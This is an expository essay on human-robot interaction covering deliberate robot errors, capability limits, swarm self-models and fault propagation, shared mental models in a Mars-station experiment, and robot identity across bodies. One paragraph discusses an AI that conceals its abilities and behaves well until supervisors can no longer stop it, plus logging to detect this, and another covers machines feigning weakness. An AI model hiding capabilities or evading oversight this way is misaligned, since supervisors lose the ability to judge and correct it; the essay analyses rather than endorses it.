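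Politeness may make people more forgiving of a robot's small mistakes. In an experiment described in *Impact of politeness and performance quality of android robots on future interaction*, people were willing to deal with a polite robot again after a minor failure. The title of another study, *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, states the opposite for wrong actions, and its review of earlier work reports that errors reduce people's trust in a robot's reliability. In *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, an editorial that Mirnig co-wrote, Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still commonly see errors as obstacles to good collaboration. The case for deliberately adding errors to win acceptance is therefore weak, and where it holds, the errors are harmless and the task is close to play.

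### Who would keep the limit

Yampolskiy later co-wrote *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020), which compares artificial stupidity with a rival approach called "eternal creativity". The rival approach separates machines that can consciously create and understand explanations from machines that can't, and treats levels of intelligence as secondary. No present machine belongs to the first group. If one ever did, nobody could predict what it would come to know, however modest its intelligence. Keeping it at a human level wouldn't make it predictable, since people's future ideas are unpredictable too.

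On this view, banning such machines would also fail to stop malicious developers from building them. The same objection applies to limits, because those most likely to misuse a powerful system have the least reason to restrict it. Supporters of eternal creativity would rather use technology to raise human abilities, including speed and memory, than limit machines. As a safety plan, this is weak because it relies on people improving as fast as machines do. Aliman and colleagues don't choose between the two approaches and say that time may show neither to be right.

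Competition also puts pressure on responsible developers. The 2018 proposal was to limit an AGI to the abilities of an average person while preserving its general intelligence. In 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra resolved nine open conjectures in geometric analysis, which hardly anyone could do. If a developer limited such a system to average ability, mathematicians would lose their reason to use it and could switch to a competitor's unrestricted system. Applying the proposal as a general ceiling on ability would now require developers to give up capabilities they already sell.

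Narrower limits are easier to keep. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, had limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could view. In *Runtime Action Interference for AI Control of AlphaStar in StarCraft II*, Chua, Wang and colleagues (2026) restricted the pace of such a player without retraining it. These limits make a contest with people fairer. They also leave the program's underlying skill intact, so whoever runs it can remove them.

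### Real, pretended and stated limits

The term "human-like limits" covers three different things, and treating them as one causes much of the confusion about trust. A real limit is one the machine can't exceed. The chess program Maia, for example, can't find the moves that the stronger program Leela finds, however important the game. A pretended limit hides an ability the machine still has, as when Google's Duplex, a program that books appointments by phone, put "uh" into its sentences. A stated limit is information the machine gives about itself, such as a robot's report that it has never lifted a glass with a thin stem.

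A real limit changes how much trust the machine deserves, but people may not notice it until something goes wrong. *Should robots display what they hear?* points out that people may even treat behaviour as entirely appropriate when engineers would class it as an error.

Pretending to have limits changes how much people trust a machine but doesn't make it safer, because the machine keeps the abilities it hides. In a game this does little harm, since players want an enemy they can beat. On the telephone, it can make someone think they are talking to a person. Mirnig and colleagues planned their robot's faults, so their finding that people liked the faulty robot more is evidence about feigned weakness.

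Training a capable system to look weak could also make it harder to detect when the system is hiding abilities from its supervisors. Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss the possibility that an AI will behave well and conceal its abilities until its supervisors can no longer stop it. To detect this, they would log everything the machine does and how much computing power each task takes, and prevent it from erasing the logs. If its designers had taught the machine to get sums wrong on purpose, the logs would be harder to interpret, because supervisors would have to work out which failures were part of the design.

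An honest statement can bring trust into line with ability if it is accurate and people act on it, but it may also affect other attitudes. Chua and colleagues told some players, but not others, how strong their StarCraft opponent was. Those who were told rated it higher for trust (4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.50) and lower for fairness (2.62, compared with 3.90), though both groups faced the same opponent with the same speed limit. These differences are only suggestive because there were just 23 responses, and the players were told about the opponent's strength rather than its limits.

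If the household robot can't hold thin stems and says so, its user can carry the wine glasses herself and leave it the plates. If it only fumbles to seem endearing, she will carry the glasses unnecessarily. If the fumbling later stops, she won't know whether the robot has improved or stopped pretending.

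## Robots that model themselves as a group

The household robot needs a description of its own gripper to warn its user about thin stems. Two robots carrying a table need a description that covers them both, because the table's path depends on how both of them move. Before robots can describe themselves as a group, each must know which of the bodies in view is its own.

### One robot finds its own body

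Chen and colleagues trained the humanoid to tell its own body from others by placing a camera about two metres in front of it and using a standard image program to cut out the outline of each body. One neural network turned the robot's 29 joint angles and its heading into a list of numbers, and a second network did the same for each outline. The researchers left out the robot's position on the floor so that it couldn't identify itself by where it stood.

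The training program gave each outline a weight that depended on how well its numbers matched the joint readings. If two outlines scored 0.80 and 0.79, the better one would get about 97% of the weight. The program then compared the weighted result with those from 31 other moments, and adjusted both networks so that the joint readings best matched the picture from the same moment. A passer-by's posture doesn't depend on the robot's joints, so giving weight to that outline made the match worse. Over many pictures, the weight moved to the outline of the robot's own body.

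With a real person in view, the trained system chose correctly 99.7% of the time. A version that averaged the outlines equally was right 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 43%, although a person and a robot look quite different. The test with two identical robots was easier than it sounds, because it took place in simulation and the researchers paired the robots' poses at random. Two robots doing the same job in sync would often hold the same pose, and the system couldn't then tell them apart by their joint readings.

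The program trained the three-dimensional self-model on the chosen outlines. It used the model to predict the outline the camera should see, and corrected the model when the prediction differed from the chosen outline. When the researchers deliberately swapped outlines so that one in ten was wrong, the overlap between the predicted and actual body was still 0.87, but a faint "ghost" of the other body began to appear in the model. With four in ten wrong, the overlap was 0.52.

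The robot used its model to guide an arm through a 20-centimetre hole to a lamp, and it succeeded in 10 of 14 settings. The model covers shape but not weight or balance, so the robot needed outside support while it copied a person's whole-body movements.

### One body made of several robots

*Awareness and Self-Awareness for Multi-Robot Organisms* (Kernbach, 2011) describes machines that, unlike the humanoid, can change which parts make up their bodies. In two European projects, SYMBRION and REPLICATOR, small robots could move separately as a swarm or dock to form an "organism" that shared energy and computing power. Kernbach hoped to use such organisms in dangerous places without people, where they would have to repair and reprogram themselves.

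Kernbach describes awareness in a collective as including common knowledge, a model of the surroundings, a model of the collective itself, and reasoning with those models, for instance to make a plan. The collective would then recognise itself, as a whole, in its environment. He likens this to the simplest forms of "collective artificial preconsciousness" and says it is very hard to achieve, especially because the system is distributed.

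The humanoid's training suggests why self-modeling is hard for a robot made of separate modules. The training method needs one complete set of joint readings for each picture. In an organism of five modules, each module measures only its own joints, so the modules must first pool their readings and match them by time. A model trained on four modules also becomes wrong when a fifth one docks. And two modules that are only touching can look the same from outside as two that have docked, though only the docked pair will move as one body.

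Kernbach's short paper describes the problem but reports no test of a collective self. The comparison with preconsciousness also sets a higher standard than an engineer needs. A robot organism that could predict whether its five modules would fit through a gap would already have a useful model of itself.

### What counts as collective awareness

Engineers often use the term "collective awareness" without saying what they mean. Fernandez-Cortizas, Perez-Saura and colleagues (2024), in *The Landscape of Collective Awareness in multi-robot systems*, searched a database for work on robots and awareness and retrieved up to 517 publications from 1992 to 2024. They found no agreed definition, and most of the works that used the term didn't define it. They propose that a system has collective awareness when it meets three conditions:

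- Each agent has some awareness of itself, its surroundings and its goal.
- The agents can communicate with each other.
- The system as a whole can combine their information into knowledge that improves what it knows or what it can do.

A swarm of cheap robots might search a building with each robot reacting only to its neighbours. The robots can communicate and have a goal, but each has little information about the swarm as a whole, so Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues credit swarms with only partial collective awareness. A team that sends its observations to a central computer, which combines them into one map, clearly meets the third condition. However, the centralised map-builders in the researchers' comparison of published systems have no information about their mission, so they seem to fall short of the first.

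A group of robots can also meet this definition of collective awareness without having a shared self-model. Each robot must have some information about its own state, but the definition doesn't require the group to describe its combined abilities. The group could therefore have a lot of information about the building and very little about itself.

Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues find that systems which organise shared knowledge in formal vocabularies do not adequately account for how uncertain that knowledge is, how risky a decision is or what happens if something fails. Most also assume a secure, stable radio link. These omissions are serious for a team that has to notice when a member breaks down. However, the review is brief and compares only about ten systems.

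*Distributed Spatial Awareness for Robot Swarms* (Jones and Hauert, 2024) describes a simulated swarm that avoids some of these faults. Each robot first assumes it is at the centre of the swarm. It tracks its own movement, measures the position of any robot within half a metre, and exchanges estimates and their uncertainties with its neighbours. The estimates gradually converge on one set of coordinates for the whole swarm, without a central computer.

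A robot can't tell whether the others agree with it yet, so it records how long it took to meet half the swarm and relies on the shared coordinates only after a set multiple of that time has passed. This delay is a crude form of self-uncertainty because it depends on elapsed time, not on evidence that the robot's estimate is right.

### EMERGE and collaborative awareness

Jones and Hauert also took part in EMERGE, a European project that ran from October 2022 to September 2026, according to LMU Munich's *EMERGE* page. The European Union chose it as one of eight projects under a call named "Awareness Inside". *Awareness in robotics* (Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues, 2024) describes all eight projects, whose ideas of awareness differ widely. ASTOUND, which worked on chatbots, used "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" more or less interchangeably. SymAware included uncertainty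 and risk in its design for drones and vehicles, which partly fills the gap that Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues found.

The call suggested that appearing "aware" could help machines gain people's trust. A robot that turns its head towards every sound may seem aware but still drop the glasses, so this aim is doubtful unless the machines are also reliable.

*EMERGE* (Bacciu, Ambriola and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "collaborative awareness" for a representation of shared existence, environment and goals that arises from the interactions of simple agents. It also assumes that the agents have no common language and no protocol agreed in advance, which makes the task difficult. In one planned test, robots from different companies would fill the same shop shelves without exchanging data directly. Each robot would have to work out what the others were doing from their movements and the state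 of the shelves.

The project's method starts from small dynamical systems, which are sets of equations for how a few quantities change over time. Bacciu and colleagues call these systems archetypes. An archetype can have attractors, which are patterns it returns to after a disturbance, as a pendulum comes back to rest after a push. Engineers connect archetypes into networks and use learning and simulated evolution to adjust the archetypes and their connections. They hope a network's attractors will represent something that no single agent senses.

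Suppose two robots are filling a shelf, and each has a unit with one stable pattern for working on the left half and another for working on the right. If seeing the other robot on the left pushes a robot's unit towards "right", and vice versa, the two units will tend to settle on opposite halves. The robots then divide the work without sending each other messages. A critic could call this coordination rather than awareness. The word "awareness" seems more justified if the pair can also use the pattern for something new, such as filling the gap when one robot leaves.

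CORDIS's *Emergent awareness from minimal collectives*, a report on the European Commission's research site, covers the project's progress up to March 2025, when it had 18 months left to run. By then the project had built more than 30 archetype units and connectors and demonstrated its tools on soft robots, warehouse swarms and cobots, which are robots that work close to people. The report gives no figures comparing any group's performance with and without collaborative awareness, so the demonstrations are evidence that parts of the method work, but much weaker evidence that those parts produced a shared awareness.

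EMERGE also studied how people treat such systems, in experiments that had involved over 3,000 participants by March 2025. Bacciu and colleagues report that people in the early experiments were keen to exploit benevolent algorithms and treated them quite differently from humans in the same situation. People might therefore take advantage of a swarm built to yield to others, even if its members understand each other well.

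### Measuring awareness without a single score

Awareness can't be measured directly, so Bacciu and colleagues propose comparing how well a system does a task with and without a particular capacity. Philosophers on the project have developed the idea. In 2024 Ophelia Deroy and others presented shared awareness among specialised machines as an alternative to general intelligence and artificial consciousness. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) outlines a way to compare machines as different as a drone swarm and a program that classifies medical images.

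They define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, whether or not the system has experiences. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it can't adapt its response to temperature or combine the temperature with other information.

They ask for an evaluation that suits the system's field of work, covers several dimensions, and can apply to one robot or a whole group. It should also predict success at particular tasks and describe more general abilities. They suggest five provisional dimensions and leave the choice of tests to whoever evaluates a given system. The last column applies the scheme, with invented tests, to a swarm that stores and fetches boxes.

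| Dimension | Information the system uses | Invented test for a warehouse swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Distance, direction and position | Find a box after someone has moved the shelves |
| Temporal | Order, duration and change | Predict when a busy aisle will be clear |
| Self-awareness | Its own physical state | Notice that a wheel is slipping |
| Metacognitive | Its own processing and confidence | Look again when a box's recorded position is doubtful |
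| Agentive | What it can do, given its surroundings and other agents | Pick two robots that can lift a heavy box together |

A single success would be weak evidence, so the evaluator would repeat the wheel test with different robots, loads and floors. The swarm would then get a profile with a separate rating for each dimension. Self-uncertainty belongs under the metacognitive dimension. *Can awareness be fairly evaluated across artificial systems?* (2026), a conference abstract on the same method, lists uncertainty among the things a system should monitor.

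The evaluator would also have to test single robots and the swarm, because the results can differ. A robot with a slipping wheel may infer from its turning motor that it is moving, while two neighbours can detect that it isn't. If the neighbours share their observations, the swarm can detect a fault that the robot misses.

An early experiment suggests that more awareness does not always make a robot swarm more efficient. *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems* (Lee, Meertens and colleagues, 2025) describes a swarm that moved boxes around a storage area. The robots knew either which quarter of the area held a box or its exact location, and could either only detect a fault or also diagnose it. According to Meertens and colleagues' summary of the results, the swarm was not most efficient when it had the most detailed information of both kinds.

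Comparing a swarm's performance with and without a self-model shows whether the model helped with that task. A swarm could have an accurate self-model and gain nothing from it because the task was too easy or the robots used the model poorly. To judge the model's accuracy, an evaluator would also need to check its predictions against what the swarm can do.

### A wheel fails

Suppose two teams of four warehouse robots each have 12 boxes to move. Each robot takes one minute per box, except Robot 3 on each team, which has a bad wheel and takes three. One team shares only a map of the boxes and the robots' positions. The other also shares a model of the team that includes each robot's current speed and strength.

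| Team | How it divides the boxes | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | Three boxes each, decided at the start | 9 minutes |
| Map only | Each robot takes the next free box | 4 to 6 minutes |
| Shared self-model | One box for robot 3, eleven for the others | 4 minutes |

The self-model saves five minutes compared with the equal split. But a team without one can get most or all of that benefit, without knowing about the wheel, if each robot takes the next free box whenever it finishes one. Under this rule, the team has moved ten boxes after three minutes, and the job takes longer than four minutes only if robot 3 picks up one of the last two.

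The self-model has more to offer when the robots' bodies affect each other. Let robot 3 and a healthy robot drive side by side, holding the two ends of a table two metres long. The healthy robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and robot 3 manages only 0.4. The table starts to turn at

(0.5 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.05 radians per second

or about 3 degrees per second, so within ten seconds it points almost 30 degrees off course. A team with a model of the pair can predict this before lifting the table. It can choose another robot, or slow the healthy one to 0.4 metres per second, so that a ten-metre trip takes 25 seconds instead of 20. On the map, the turn appears only once it has begun. The robots might still correct it in an open hall, but in a narrow aisle the table may already have hit a shelf.

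This self-model is more than a map with speeds added, because the robots couldn't predict from the map and speeds alone that the table will turn. They also need a rule for how their bodies act together, and they have to use it to choose what to do. Ordinary data sharing becomes a shared self-model at about that point. A team whose members work separately may have little use for one.

A robot that predicts what its teammates will do can also detect a fault that nobody has reported. *Bugs with Features* (2025) describes one of the most severe failures in collective motion, in which a robot stops permanently and its neighbours don't recognise it as faulty. If they steer by the movement of those around them, the stopped robot can hold them back. In his thesis, Millard has each robot simulate its neighbours and compare the simulation with their actual behaviour. For example, if the simulation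 shows that a neighbour should have crossed an aisle by now and it hasn't, the robot can infer that the neighbour is faulty.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes sending a robot for repair earlier, while it can still drive there. In simulated foraging, motor and sensor failures caused large drops in performance for some combinations of behaviour, surroundings and swarm size, contrary to the common view that swarms easily tolerate the loss of individuals.

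### One robot's mistake becomes everyone's

A shared model can also spread a fault's effects. Suppose robot 3 counts the turns of its slipping wheel and concludes that it is 6 metres down the aisle, with a stated error of 0.1 metres. A neighbour sees it at 4 metres, with an error of 0.2, and the neighbour is right. In Jones and Hauert's swarm, a more precise estimate counts for more. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with errors σ₁ and σ₂, the standard formula is

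Combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Robot 3's estimate gets a weight of 100 and the neighbour's a weight of 25, so the result is (600 + 100) / 125 = 5.6 metres. This is closer to the wrong answer because the faulty robot is more confident, so one robot's poor calibration affects the whole group. If robot 3 had allowed for slipping and stated an error of 1 metre, its weight would have been 1 and the result 4.1 metres.

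The team could also check whether the estimates are compatible before combining them. These two differ by 2 metres, about nine times the difference expected from their stated errors. This is strong evidence of a fault, and averaging the estimates discards it.

The warehouse version of Jones and Hauert's swarm shows how a false belief could spread. Each robot records where it believes every cargo carrier is. When two robots meet, the newer sighting replaces the older one, even if it is less precise, because the carrier may have moved. Suppose one robot in a swarm of 16 misreads its position and records a carrier in the wrong corner. If each robot that holds the false record passes it to one other in every round of meetings, it can replace the older, correct record in all 16 robots after four rounds.

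Their rule for exploring could prolong the mistake. Once the robots have a record for every carrier, they head for the carrier with the oldest sighting. The false record is the newest, so they will check it last. Even if a robot reaches the corner and finds it empty, the false record stays, because only a sighting of the carrier can replace it. The swarm recovers when a robot happens to see the carrier in its true position.

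A team that shares only a map faces this danger too, but a team with a shared self-model can also be wrong about its own abilities. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2024) measures a fault detector by the share of a robot's faulty time it flags correctly and the share of its healthy time it flags by mistake. Suppose these figures are 90% and 5%, and one robot in a swarm of 20 is faulty. At any moment, the detector raises an average of 0.9 correct flags and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones, so more than half of the flags point to healthy robots. If the team stops using every robot that is flagged, it will lose more healthy robots than faulty ones.

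Requiring two robots to report a fault independently would remove most false alarms, but it would also delay the response to a real fault. A robot that repeats what it has heard adds no evidence, so its report would not count. Jones and Hauert's method partly prevents this repetition in the shared coordinates, because a robot subtracts its own earlier contribution from a neighbour's estimate before using it, though the contribution can still return through a third robot.

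Another remedy is for the robots to communicate less. *When less is more*, a paper by Talamali and colleagues listed on the University of Sheffield's *Swarm Awareness project* page, reports that robot swarms adapt better to change when their communication is constrained. A plausible reason is that a few robots with new information can hold on to it when the majority can't reach them all at once. The same constraint would slow the spread of a false record to all 16 warehouse robots, but it would also slow the spread of correct ones.

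The easiest way for a designer to help is to record where each belief came from. If a warehouse manager asks four robots for a missing carrier and all four name the same corner, she will probably take that as strong confirmation. If the record shows that three of them copied the fourth, she has only one sighting, and she may want to check that robot's wheels for problems.

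## Robots that share a team model with people

Robots can copy their records to each other but not into a human teammate's mind, so a team that includes people relies on a shared mental model. Psychologists have long linked such models to better coordination in human teams. *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) proposed a way for machines to use them too.

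Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, put a version of that framework into two simulated robots and had people work with them. The researchers varied only what the robots shared with each other, so the experiment tests whether robots work better when they have information about each other. It does not test what the robots would gain from information about the person.

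### A database for two robots

Each participant played an astronaut in orbit around Mars. Her main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover on the surface read out a set of coordinates every 60 seconds. Meanwhile, fuel tubes kept breaking in the ship's three wings, Alpha, Beta and Gamma. She had to switch off a damaged tube before one of the two robots could repair it.

The robots' shared model was a database of logical statements. It recorded the damage to each of 72 tubes and whether the tube was on, as well as each robot's location, current activity and abilities. It also recorded that the astronaut outranked both robots, but it included nothing about her knowledge or goals.

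When a robot inspected a wing, it entered the damage it found into a database that both robots used. When a robot took on the goal of repairing a tube, the program inferred that the robot was repairing that tube, and updated the entry when the repair was finished. The astronaut could also tell a robot a fact, which the robot accepted unless it already had contradictory information. Because the robots shared the database, each had access to the other's entries immediately, without any message passing.

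A robot with no new order from the astronaut inspected its wing and went to the most damaged tube. If the tube was off, the robot repaired it. If it was still on, the robot told her so and moved to the next one. When nothing was left to do, it went to the next wing that, according to its database, contained no robot. When asked which tubes were damaged, a robot used the database to list those that either of them had found.

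This is a limited shared self-model. It describes both robots and guides their choices, but its only rule about them as a pair is that they should avoid ending up in the same wing.

### One wasted trip

In the comparison condition, each robot had its own database and learned about the other only if the astronaut passed the information on. Suppose Robot One has finished in Alpha, and Robot Two is finishing in Beta after being in Gamma earlier. Two damaged tubes in Gamma are switched off and ready for repair. This example is invented, but the travel time of about 30 seconds between wings and the five-second pause after each action come from the experiment. The table leaves out inspection time.

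| Time | Shared database | Separate databases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Robot One's database places Robot Two in Beta, so it leaves for Gamma | Robot One's database still places Robot Two in Gamma, so it leaves for Beta |
| 30 s | It reaches Gamma, where two tubes need repair | It reaches Beta, where Robot Two has left nothing to repair |
| 65 s | It has had half a minute to work on the tubes | At best, it reaches Gamma |

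The last entry is correct only if Robot One has meanwhile corrected its mistake about Robot Two. Otherwise, Robot One follows its rule and returns to Alpha, leaving Gamma unvisited until Robot Two goes there.

The astronaut could prevent the wasted trip by telling Robot One where Robot Two is. But the robots correctly interpreted only half of the instructions people gave them. If they understood facts no more reliably, she would need two attempts on average, and she would have to start again whenever a robot moved. Each attempt would distract her from the rover's next announcement. In practice, people rarely shared such information with the robots.

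The shared database can also keep the astronaut from overlooking a damaged tube. Suppose Robot One reports that a damaged tube in Alpha is still on, and the astronaut is too busy with the map to notice. If she later asks Robot Two which tubes are damaged, it will include that one only if the robots share their records.

### Better teamwork, but no lighter workload

Gervits and colleagues recruited 36 people for the task, set in a virtual-reality room, and analysed the results of 26, 13 in each condition. The better a team looked after the tubes, the longer the task lasted. A team that neither switched off nor repaired any tubes would finish after 326 seconds.

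| Measure | Separate databases | Shared database | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the task | 516 s | 689 s | 0.003 |
| Accuracy on the rover map | 63% | 81% | 0.024 |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% | 0.001 |
| Average time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s | 0.145 |
| Instructions interpreted correctly | 50% | 50% | 0.976 |
| Workload rating | 4.24 | 4.12 | 0.564 |
| Situational awareness rating | 5.73 | 5.59 | 0.726 |

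Ten of the 13 people with the shared database earned a performance bonus, compared with four of the 13 without it. The group with the database was no better at giving instructions, so that can't explain the difference. Gervits and colleagues had predicted that people would feel just as busy with the database as without it, because they would put any effort they saved into the map. The ratings are consistent with this, but groups of 13 are too small to show that workload was the same.

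The performance results also have weaknesses. Eight of the ten people left out of the analysis had either finished within a minute of the shortest possible time or scored zero on the map, which the researchers took as a sign that these people hadn't followed the instructions. But duration and map accuracy are also the outcomes being compared, so the exclusions could have enlarged or reduced the difference, depending on which condition those people came from, which the paper doesn't report. People in the shared condition also heard an extra sentence explaining that the robots could share information. This may have led some of them to supervise the robots less, leaving more time for the map.

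Gervits and colleagues argue that they have not just repeated the finding that communication helps teams, because their robots never sent each other anything. This distinction matters more to an engineer, who has to keep a common database running and connected, than it does for explaining the result. Robots that radioed every move and discovery to each other would have had the same information, and the experiment did not include a group that worked that way.

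The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from the robots' descriptions of themselves, because the database combined facts about the robots with facts about the tubes. In the invented episode, Robot One saves the 35 seconds because it has Robot Two's location, which belongs to a self-model. The reminder about the tube in Alpha needs only a shared list of damage. A third group of robots that shared the damage list but not their own locations would have separated the two effects. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that sharing current information helps, but only indirect evidence that a shared self-model does.

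### What the person has missed

A robot that kept track of the astronaut's knowledge could have repeated its warning about the tube when she missed it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, studied how often such gaps arise between people. Twenty pairs played a video game in which one partner had written descriptions of targets but couldn't see far, and the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions. The researchers used a language model to track what each partner believed and to classify the differences:

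- An omission is something one partner believes that is missing from the other's picture of the task.
- In a contradiction, one partner believes something and the other believes its opposite.
- A false belief conflicts with the known facts.
- An unsupported belief is one that nothing available confirms or refutes.

They counted 1,447 differences over four eight-minute levels, or about 18 per pair per level. Omissions were the most common kind, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare. If robots and people diverge in the same way, a robot would help more by mentioning what its partner has missed than by correcting her errors.

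It would have to be selective, though, because at that rate a robot that pointed out every difference would interrupt about once every 27 seconds. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that a team can tolerate omissions when its members can ask for information as they need it, and that omissions do the most harm when the consequences can't be undone. *Human robot alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, also treats the amount of agreement a task needs as an open question. Detecting the differences is a further problem. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested language models on this job against recorded team dialogues in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2026).

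There is some direct evidence that people value a robot that keeps track of what they are thinking. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) describes an experiment based on a cooking video game, with 27 people in the analysis. Participants whose robot used a model of their mind to choose its explanations rated it significantly more helpful than other groups rated a robot that followed simpler rules (p < 0.01) or the control robot (p = 0.023). These ratings don't show whether meals were ready sooner. The robot modelled its partner, so the benefit didn't come from a shared self-model.

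Teammates may achieve some of this by talking, without having to infer each other's mental states. *Let's Think Together!* reports on teams of three, with one or two AI members, that allocated scarce resources in a simulated emergency. These mixed teams benefited especially from talking about actions and stating shared goals explicitly.

### Displays and trust

A display can correct what a person believes about a robot even if the robot has no model of that person. People often assume that a robot sees as widely as they do, and ask it for objects outside its view. Wang, Phatak and Ocampo (2025) designed four augmented-reality markers that show a robot's field of view over the scene. A user who wanted the robot to hand her a cup could then see that the cup was outside its view and move it.

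At Imperial College London, Chacón Quesada, Estévez Casado and Demiris (2024), in *On the effect of augmented-reality multi-user interfaces and shared mental models*, tested whether a display of this general kind affects trust. Their interface let several people work with a four-legged robot and was meant to give them a common understanding of it. They divided 37 people into three groups:

| Group | Setting | Robot |
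|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with the robot | Reliable |
| 2 | One person with the robot | Unreliable |
| 3 | Several people, with the shared interface | Unreliable |

Group 2 answered the trust questionnaires differently from group 1. Group 3's answers were closer to group 1's, although the robots in groups 2 and 3 were equally unreliable. Chacón Quesada and colleagues cautiously conclude that combining the interface with a shared mental model is a promising way to calibrate trust.

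The result could also be a warning, because people should trust an unreliable robot less than a reliable one. If they did trust the unreliable robot less when they were alone with it, the interface seems to have made them respond more as if it were reliable. That would be an improvement if people alone had trusted the robot too little, or if the group could make up for its failures, but otherwise it would be over-trust. Researchers can't determine which it was from trust questionnaires alone.

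A fourth group, with the interface and a reliable robot, would have helped show whether the interface improves people's judgment of the robot or merely reassures them. If it merely reassures them, the gap in trust between the reliable and unreliable robots should shrink when people use it, rather than remain clear. Group 3 also had both the display and other people present, so the study can't separate their effects.

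Other people can affect how much someone trusts a robot. Schroepfer, Schauffel and colleagues (2023), in *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"*, draw on a project that uses flying, swimming and crawling robots to inspect ships. They point out that an observer who sees a crawler move erratically may decide that nothing is wrong if its operator looks calm. The operator's calm is reassuring only if the operator has noticed the movement. They recommend briefings before and during the work, explanations from the engineers who built the robots, and displays suited to each person's role. They say that repeated debriefings in their project led to better-calibrated trust, but they give no measurements.

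### Swarms that seem friendly

People also form impressions of a group of robots from the way it moves. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) showed 90 people videos of ten simulated robots searching a square arena for a hidden target area. A robot that found the target broadcast its location to neighbouring robots for up to 16 seconds while continuing to explore, and then went to the target. The researchers varied how long the robots broadcast, how far apart they stayed and how fast they moved, which gave 125 different swarms.

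Swarms that broadcast for longer seemed warmer, meaning friendlier and more cooperative, and swarms that spread out more seemed more competent. The effects were modest. Increasing the broadcast time from zero to 16 seconds raised the warmth rating by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The robots' speed affected neither rating.

These impressions predicted people's choice of swarm teammates better than completion time did. On a common scale, competence had a weight of 0.92, warmth 0.74 and quick completion 0.12. The last figure probably understates the importance of performance, because finishing quickly may have made a swarm seem more competent, and that effect would be counted under competence. The same people also gave all three ratings, so a generally good impression could have raised them together.

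In a second experiment, 16 people each steered one robot in the swarm. Swarms that observers had rated high on both qualities received lower ratings, and those rated low on both received higher ones. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to taking part. Chance could produce the same pattern, because each swarm had received only about 11 ratings from observers, and some of the highest and lowest averages were probably flukes that new raters would not repeat.

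The researchers didn't measure trust, and the robots had no shared self-model. They passed on the target's location but had no information about where the other robots were. Even so, people interpreted a long broadcast as robots helping each other. The astronaut's robots shared much more, but through a database she couldn't see. A designer who wanted a swarm to seem friendly could therefore keep it broadcasting after every robot had the location, which would delay the robots without giving them new information.

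## One robot identity in several bodies

The two repair robots in the Mars experiment had separate bodies and names, even when they shared a database. Their designers could have given both robots one name without changing the database. A robot's identity (the "someone" people take it to be) can therefore differ from its mind (in this research, the software that controls it).

### Four ways to match identities to bodies

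In 2019 Michal Luria and colleagues described four arrangements of identities and bodies. Researchers still use them, for instance in *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* (2026). The terms in the second column come from *You Had Me at Hello* (Bejarano, Reig and colleagues, 2022). The examples are invented.

| Arrangement | Term | Everyday example |
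|---|---|---|
| One identity per body | One-for-one | Two robot vacuum cleaners, Max upstairs and Ida downstairs, have different voices |
| One identity that moves between bodies | Re-embodiment | An assistant falls silent in the kitchen speaker and continues the conversation in the car |
| One identity in many bodies at once | One-for-all | Every self-service till in a shop speaks as "Sam" and can refer to a complaint made at another till |
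| Several identities in one body | Co-embodiment | A car's loudspeaker carries both the carmaker's assistant and the one on the driver's phone |

Robots that share a name don't always share a memory. In *Identity Performance in Multi-Robot Distributed Systems*, Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2020) distinguish a "hive mind", which is one identity spread over many bodies, from many copies of one identity, and give Amazon's Alexa as an example of copies. If each till in a shop called itself Sam but stored only its own conversations, the tills would be copies too. A customer would hear the same voice either way, and might not notice the difference until she mentioned a complaint she had made at another till.

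Williams and colleagues also discuss the Gateway, a station NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon, and its free-flying Astrobee robots. They argue that we can view the station and robots as one system with several bodies, and that the robots' separate identities are a performance for people's benefit.

### Trusting a body and trusting an identity

Suppose Astrobee 2 finds a leak on the Gateway while the only astronaut is beside Astrobee 1. The system could warn her through Astrobee 1 in three ways:

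- "There's a leak in the logistics module" may build trust in the system as a whole.
- "Astrobee 2 says there's a leak" may build trust in each robot, with its name and body taken together.
- "This is Astrobee 2. There's a leak" may lead her to trust names and bodies separately, because one robot's identity is speaking from another's body.

Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) introduced Deconstructed Trustee Theory, which holds that people can trust a robot's body and its identity to different degrees. The theory also predicts that this gap in trust can change when a robot shows that identities can move between bodies, or when it does something blameworthy.

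In an online test of the theory, 210 people watched a short video of two simulated Astrobees, a purple one called Bumble and a yellow one called Honey. The purple robot flew away and the yellow one stayed. At the end, a voice from the yellow body reported an air leak, which Bumble had discovered in some versions and caused in others. Either Honey reported what Bumble had done, or Bumble took over the yellow body and gave the report in its own voice. Participants then rated the reliability and capability of each body and each identity.

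When Bumble caused the leak, people lost more trust in the Bumble identity than in the purple body. They also rated the yellow body as less reliable than the Honey identity. When Bumble's voice took over the yellow body, people were less likely to think they could reasonably trust that body to be capable.

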